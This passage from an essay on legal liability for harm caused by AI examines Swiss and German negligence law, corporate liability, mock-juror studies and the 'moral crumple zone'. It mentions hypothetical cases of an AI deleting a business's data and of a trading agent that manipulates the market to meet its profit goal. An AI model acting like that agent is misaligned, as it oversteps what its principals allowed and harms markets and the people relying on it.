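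Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the machine's share of the fault when people learn that the machine cannot be at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in civil cases, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault in percentages between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company offering it (the deployer). Just over a third of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

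One juror at first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the AI's share had all passed to the deployer, the deployer would have had 55 per cent. Instead, the juror gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, so the deployer's share fell. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Many of these jurors had increased everyone's share in proportion, but in about a quarter of the judgements the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

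The numbers are small, and the jurors were deciding about compensation, not punishment, but the results still complicate Simmler's third hypothesis. Her students mostly shifted blame to the companies. Nguyen and colleagues mention similar earlier findings by Lima and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. The mock jurors' decisions show that blame can also shift to the person who typed the prompt or the person who got hurt.

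## Can criminal law follow the shift, and should it?

Simmler's students could hold a company responsible by ticking a box, but a Swiss prosecutor has to prove an offence, and Simmler doubts that existing law covers many of the people and firms the students chose. Swiss courts can convict a company only in narrow circumstances, and an individual of negligence only for a specific failure. If the public shifts responsibility for a derailment to the software company and wants it punished, but the court has to acquit it, the result is the mismatch that Danaher called a retribution gap.

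Legislators could try to close the gap by giving the public what it wants, but the law might then punish a company that had done nothing wrong. Simmler thinks lawyers should take the public's view seriously, but she would close gaps only where necessary and keep punishment as a last resort. She warns that the urge to blame someone could otherwise lead to arbitrary decisions. She leaves open what makes closing a gap necessary. The reason might be that the public would otherwise lose faith in the courts, or that someone who deserves punishment is escaping it. Her theory that punishment stabilises norms suggests the first reason, but because she insists on culpability, the risk of losing public faith can never be enough by itself.

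### Who was negligent when the train derailed?

Nobody in Simmler's train case meant to cause harm, so a prosecutor would have to charge someone with negligent homicide. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person is negligent if she fails to consider the consequences of her actions, or disregards them, because she did not take the care that her circumstances and personal abilities required. In practice, a court must find that the defendant helped to cause the deaths and breached a duty of care, that the deaths were foreseeable and proper care would have prevented them, and that the risk she took was greater than the law permits.

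If the driver was supposed to monitor the autopilot and had time to brake, all the steps are easy. If she had no way to intervene, the prosecutor would have to find an earlier mistake, such as setting off despite a warning light. The programmer did make a mistake in the autopilot, but the court would still have to ask whether a careful programmer would have found it. The most likely defendant at the railway is the manager who approved the autopilot, particularly if drivers had told him that it was behaving oddly near switches.

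Criminal liability is harder to establish when the autopilot learns. Milan Schäfer's 2024 book on German law examines the negligence of those who make deep neural networks, and Schiemann (2025), in *Milan Schäfer*, largely endorses its conclusions. Schäfer finds causation the least difficult step. A court only needs to know that the train would not have derailed if the company had not released the autopilot, even if nobody can reconstruct how the network reached its decision. The same usually holds for an engineer who approved her own part of the system for further use. The company can't argue that the autopilot broke the chain of causation, because the law does not treat the autopilot as a responsible third party.

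Matthias thought that unpredictability would excuse the maker. Schäfer sees the opposite risk, that too many people could be convicted because harm is foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that the autopilot would misjudge this particular switch, but every maker knows that such systems sometimes go wrong. If that knowledge were enough for negligence, it would be a crime to sell even an autopilot that drove more safely than any human. Schäfer therefore treats foreseeability only as an indication of negligence and weighs the system's benefits against its dangers.

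A permitted risk is a danger the law tolerates because the activity is useful and those in charge have taken proper precautions. Schäfer's test for it compares error rates. Suppose human drivers misread ten switches in a million and the best existing autopilot misreads four. A company that sold a new autopilot that misreads six would be negligent, because a safer alternative exists, even though the new one is better than a human. One that misreads three would pass, provided its makers had also taken every reasonable step to reduce the risk further. Even then, the company would have to let a qualified person approve each decision if that was practicable and made the train safer. Where another law bans a system outright, as Schäfer thought German law banned fully autonomous cars, anyone who sells it is negligent however well it drives.

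A test before sale measures the autopilot at a single moment. The autopilot may misread three switches in a million at delivery and twelve in a million a year later, after learning from its own data. Schäfer judges the design as of the day the product went on the market, but he also requires the manufacturer to keep observing the product afterwards. So in the most advanced version of the train case, much depends on what the company knew before the accident. The case against those who decided to leave the trains in service would be strong if staff had seen the error rate rising, but there may be no case against anyone if the derailment was the first sign of trouble.

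Proving that an accident was avoidable can also be difficult. If an engineer skipped one of several hundred tests, the prosecution must show that this test would have exposed the fault, which is hard if the autopilot only learned its mistake after delivery. Schäfer sees few difficulties of this kind that are specific to AI, since a company that should not have sold the system at all could have avoided the accident by not selling it. But he concedes that proof can be a serious problem in large organisations, when an employee made a mistake but did not sell the system, use it or approve her own contribution. Schiemann wonders whether such employees deserve punishment anyway. Schäfer concludes that existing German law is adequate, and that a few people will go unpunished because criminal law was never supposed to cover everything.

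Bo (2022), in *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control?*, also argues that programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons keep control once the machine is in use, because their control begins early in development and extends to how the system behaves later. A programmer may escape liability for some risks inherent in the technology, but she should answer for those she could understand and foresee. This is plausible for someone who decides what an autopilot may learn from or limits its speed at a switch, but less so for someone who wrote one component and never saw the finished system.

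Quarck reads German negligence law similarly but is alarmed by the result. If the manufacturer, the programmer and the user have all met their duties, the doctrine of permitted risk will usually protect them all. He calls this a diffusion of responsibility and believes the law cannot tolerate it, because people would lose confidence in legal norms. Spilgies replies that Quarck ignores the many writers who doubt that this diffusion exists, and merely asserts a need to punish. Spilgies adds that one could use the same reasoning to demand criminal penalties for children who cause damage, and would consider restorative justice or technical compliance measures instead.

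Schäfer and Quarck agree that a careful maker isn't criminally liable, but disagree about whether this is a defect, a question negligence law can't settle. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, also examines whether permitted risk could leave nobody liable. Simmler's survey offers only limited support for Quarck's proposal to punish the machine, since it suggests that people want a culprit but seldom choose the machine.

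Some of these acquittals should become rarer with experience. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law studies what it calls "AI crime", in which an AI agent pursues its assigned goal in a way that breaks the law and that its developers or users did not want. Suppose a bank tells an agent to increase trading profits and the agent starts manipulating the market. The first bank to which this happens may be able to say that nobody could have expected it, but that will be harder to argue for later banks, which will have read about the earlier cases.

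### The supervisor who takes the blame

A train driver who merely monitors an autopilot barely controls it. The autopilot might drive perfectly for four hours, then misread a switch two seconds before the train reaches it. Yet the driver looks like the easiest person to convict, and most of Simmler's students blamed her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the driver absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

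Negligence law ought to prevent this. If no one could have reacted within two seconds, the driver could not have avoided the accident and the court must acquit her. But a court may see that her job description required her to supervise the autopilot and assume that she was able to.

Janneke de Snaijer sees a similar unfairness in how Swiss law already treats surgeons who work with robots that carry out limited tasks independently during operations. She concludes that the law holds surgeons responsible for these robots to an unreasonable degree, while also requiring them to use new technology to improve the quality of surgery (summarised in Gless and Whalen-Bridge 2024, *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*). A surgeon can't avoid the risk by refusing to work with the robot, so Swiss law would have to let her trust it to some extent.

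Gless and Whalen-Bridge's volume also considers machines that supervise people. Suppose two train drivers are equally tired and both cause accidents, but only one had a device in her cab that detected her fatigue and warned her to stop. A court might judge her more severely because she ignored the warning. That seems fair if the device was reliable. If it gave false alarms every day, she had some reason to ignore it, and the railway should have to explain why it hadn't fixed the device.

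### Can a court convict the company?

The students often blamed organisations, so whether the law can follow their judgments depends heavily on corporate criminal liability. In Switzerland, Article 102 of the Criminal Code sets out two separate rules for this liability.

Under its first paragraph, a company is liable if someone committed a felony or misdemeanour in the course of its business and the company is so badly organised that nobody can attribute the act to a particular person. The maximum fine is five million francs. The second paragraph covers only a short list of offences, such as bribery, money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It makes a company liable, whether or not any individual is, if the company failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence. Negligent homicide is not on the list, so after a derailment the prosecutor would have to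 rely on the first paragraph.

Suppose an engineer carelessly disabled a safety check, and the software company's records are so poor that nobody can find out who it was. Article 102 suits this case well, because it addresses a form of the problem of many hands. But even here, negligence depends partly on a person's own abilities, which a court can't easily assess without knowing who the person is.

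Suppose that all the engineers worked carefully and the autopilot learned the faulty behaviour on the track. No human has committed negligent homicide, and the autopilot cannot commit it, so there is no offence to attribute to the company, however chaotic its records are. Article 102 therefore does nothing to close the gap that Matthias described.

It would also disappoint the public in a more ordinary case. If the court can tell from the company's excellent records which engineer disabled the safety check, it can convict her, but the first paragraph then no longer applies to the company. Many of Simmler's students wanted to hold a company responsible alongside an individual, which Swiss law allows for bribery but not for a fatal derailment.

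Weigend would go further than Article 102 in one respect. According to Gless and Whalen-Bridge, he develops the idea that the reasons for attributing an employee's conduct to a company might also apply to a robot's conduct. But he would limit criminal liability to cases where people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. A company whose engineers had all been careful would therefore also escape liability. In Germany the debate is at an earlier stage. German lawyers have long argued over whether to have a guilt-based corporate criminal law at all, as Schiemann (2025) notes in *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*.

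A company may plainly have failed to do something it should have done even when it is hard to say that any one employee was negligent. For example, each department may test its own component properly while nobody has the job of testing the components together. Simmler insists that a court must be able to say which expectation a company has not met, because otherwise punishing it will neither stabilise the norm nor prevent further harm. A legislature could meet that condition and still add negligent homicide to the list in Article 102, as long as an organisational failure remained part of the offence. It would also have to say whether such a failure is enough when no individual was negligent.

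### Punishment without fault

A simpler reform would be to punish the software company for every derailment its autopilot causes, even if the company was not careless. English-speaking countries have many such strict liability offences, but most of Western Europe rejects them. Simmler, who wrote an article on the subject in 2020, does not want them used for harm caused by machines, although her students seemed not to mind the idea.

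Her first objection is that punishment without culpability is unjust. She also thinks it would make criminal law less effective. If a company took every required precaution, punishing it could not reaffirm a rule, because it broke none, and its competitors could not learn from the conviction what to do differently. The conviction might push them to be even more careful, or to stop selling autopilots, but strict liability in civil law can create the same pressure without calling anybody a criminal.

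The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* argues that civil law is not enough, because damages do not really deter industrial companies if the companies or their insurers can include the cost in their calculations beforehand. This is a serious objection to Simmler's suggestion that the threat of damages may sometimes make prosecution unnecessary. But the objection doesn't justify strict liability, because a company can also budget for fines, especially if they are capped at five million francs. The argument best supports prosecuting individual managers who were at fault, and the *Infobrief* itself treats human misconduct as a basic condition of criminal liability.

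Courts could also in effect introduce strict liability by deciding that it is negligent to expose people to any machine whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. According to Gless and Whalen-Bridge's volume, this might be reasonable when such robots first come onto the market, but in the long run strict licensing rules and compensation would be better than punishing people merely for developing and selling learning robots. Simmler also thinks the law of negligence may need careful adaptation, but warns against stretching it too far.

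Schäfer considers a different reform, which would make it a crime to develop an AI system improperly even if nobody gets hurt. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a skipped test led to a death, but engineers would also be punished for mistakes that had no consequences. Both Schäfer and Schiemann are sceptical about extending criminal law so far. The reform would still require fault, which makes it easier to defend than strict liability.

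### Setting the duties in advance

General prohibitions on killing and injuring people don't specify how much testing an engineer must do. Gless and Whalen-Bridge's volume therefore favors specific rules for producing, programming and using robots, but expresses doubt that national laws can achieve much when the products circulate worldwide.

Switzerland has begun to write such rules for cars. Since March 2025, its law has allowed drivers using an approved automated system on motorways to let go of the wheel and stop constantly watching the traffic. They must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. Cars may also park themselves in designated car parks, and driverless vehicles may travel on officially approved routes while an operator monitors them from a control centre.

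These rules change what a court can call negligent. Before, a driver who looked away from the road was breaching her duty of care. If she now looks away while using an approved system as the law allows, the prosecutor can't charge her for that alone, but can still charge her if she ignores a request to take over and someone dies as a result. The rules move part of the duty away from the user, and everyone can read them before any accident happens. The manufacturer is not automatically guilty when the driver is innocent, because the prosecutor still has to prove that somebody there was at fault.

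The new role of operator could also become another moral crumple zone. Someone who watches a single minibus on a quiet route can probably stop it in time. If her employer gave her twenty to watch, she would be no more able to prevent an accident than the train driver with two seconds to brake, but the police would still question her first.
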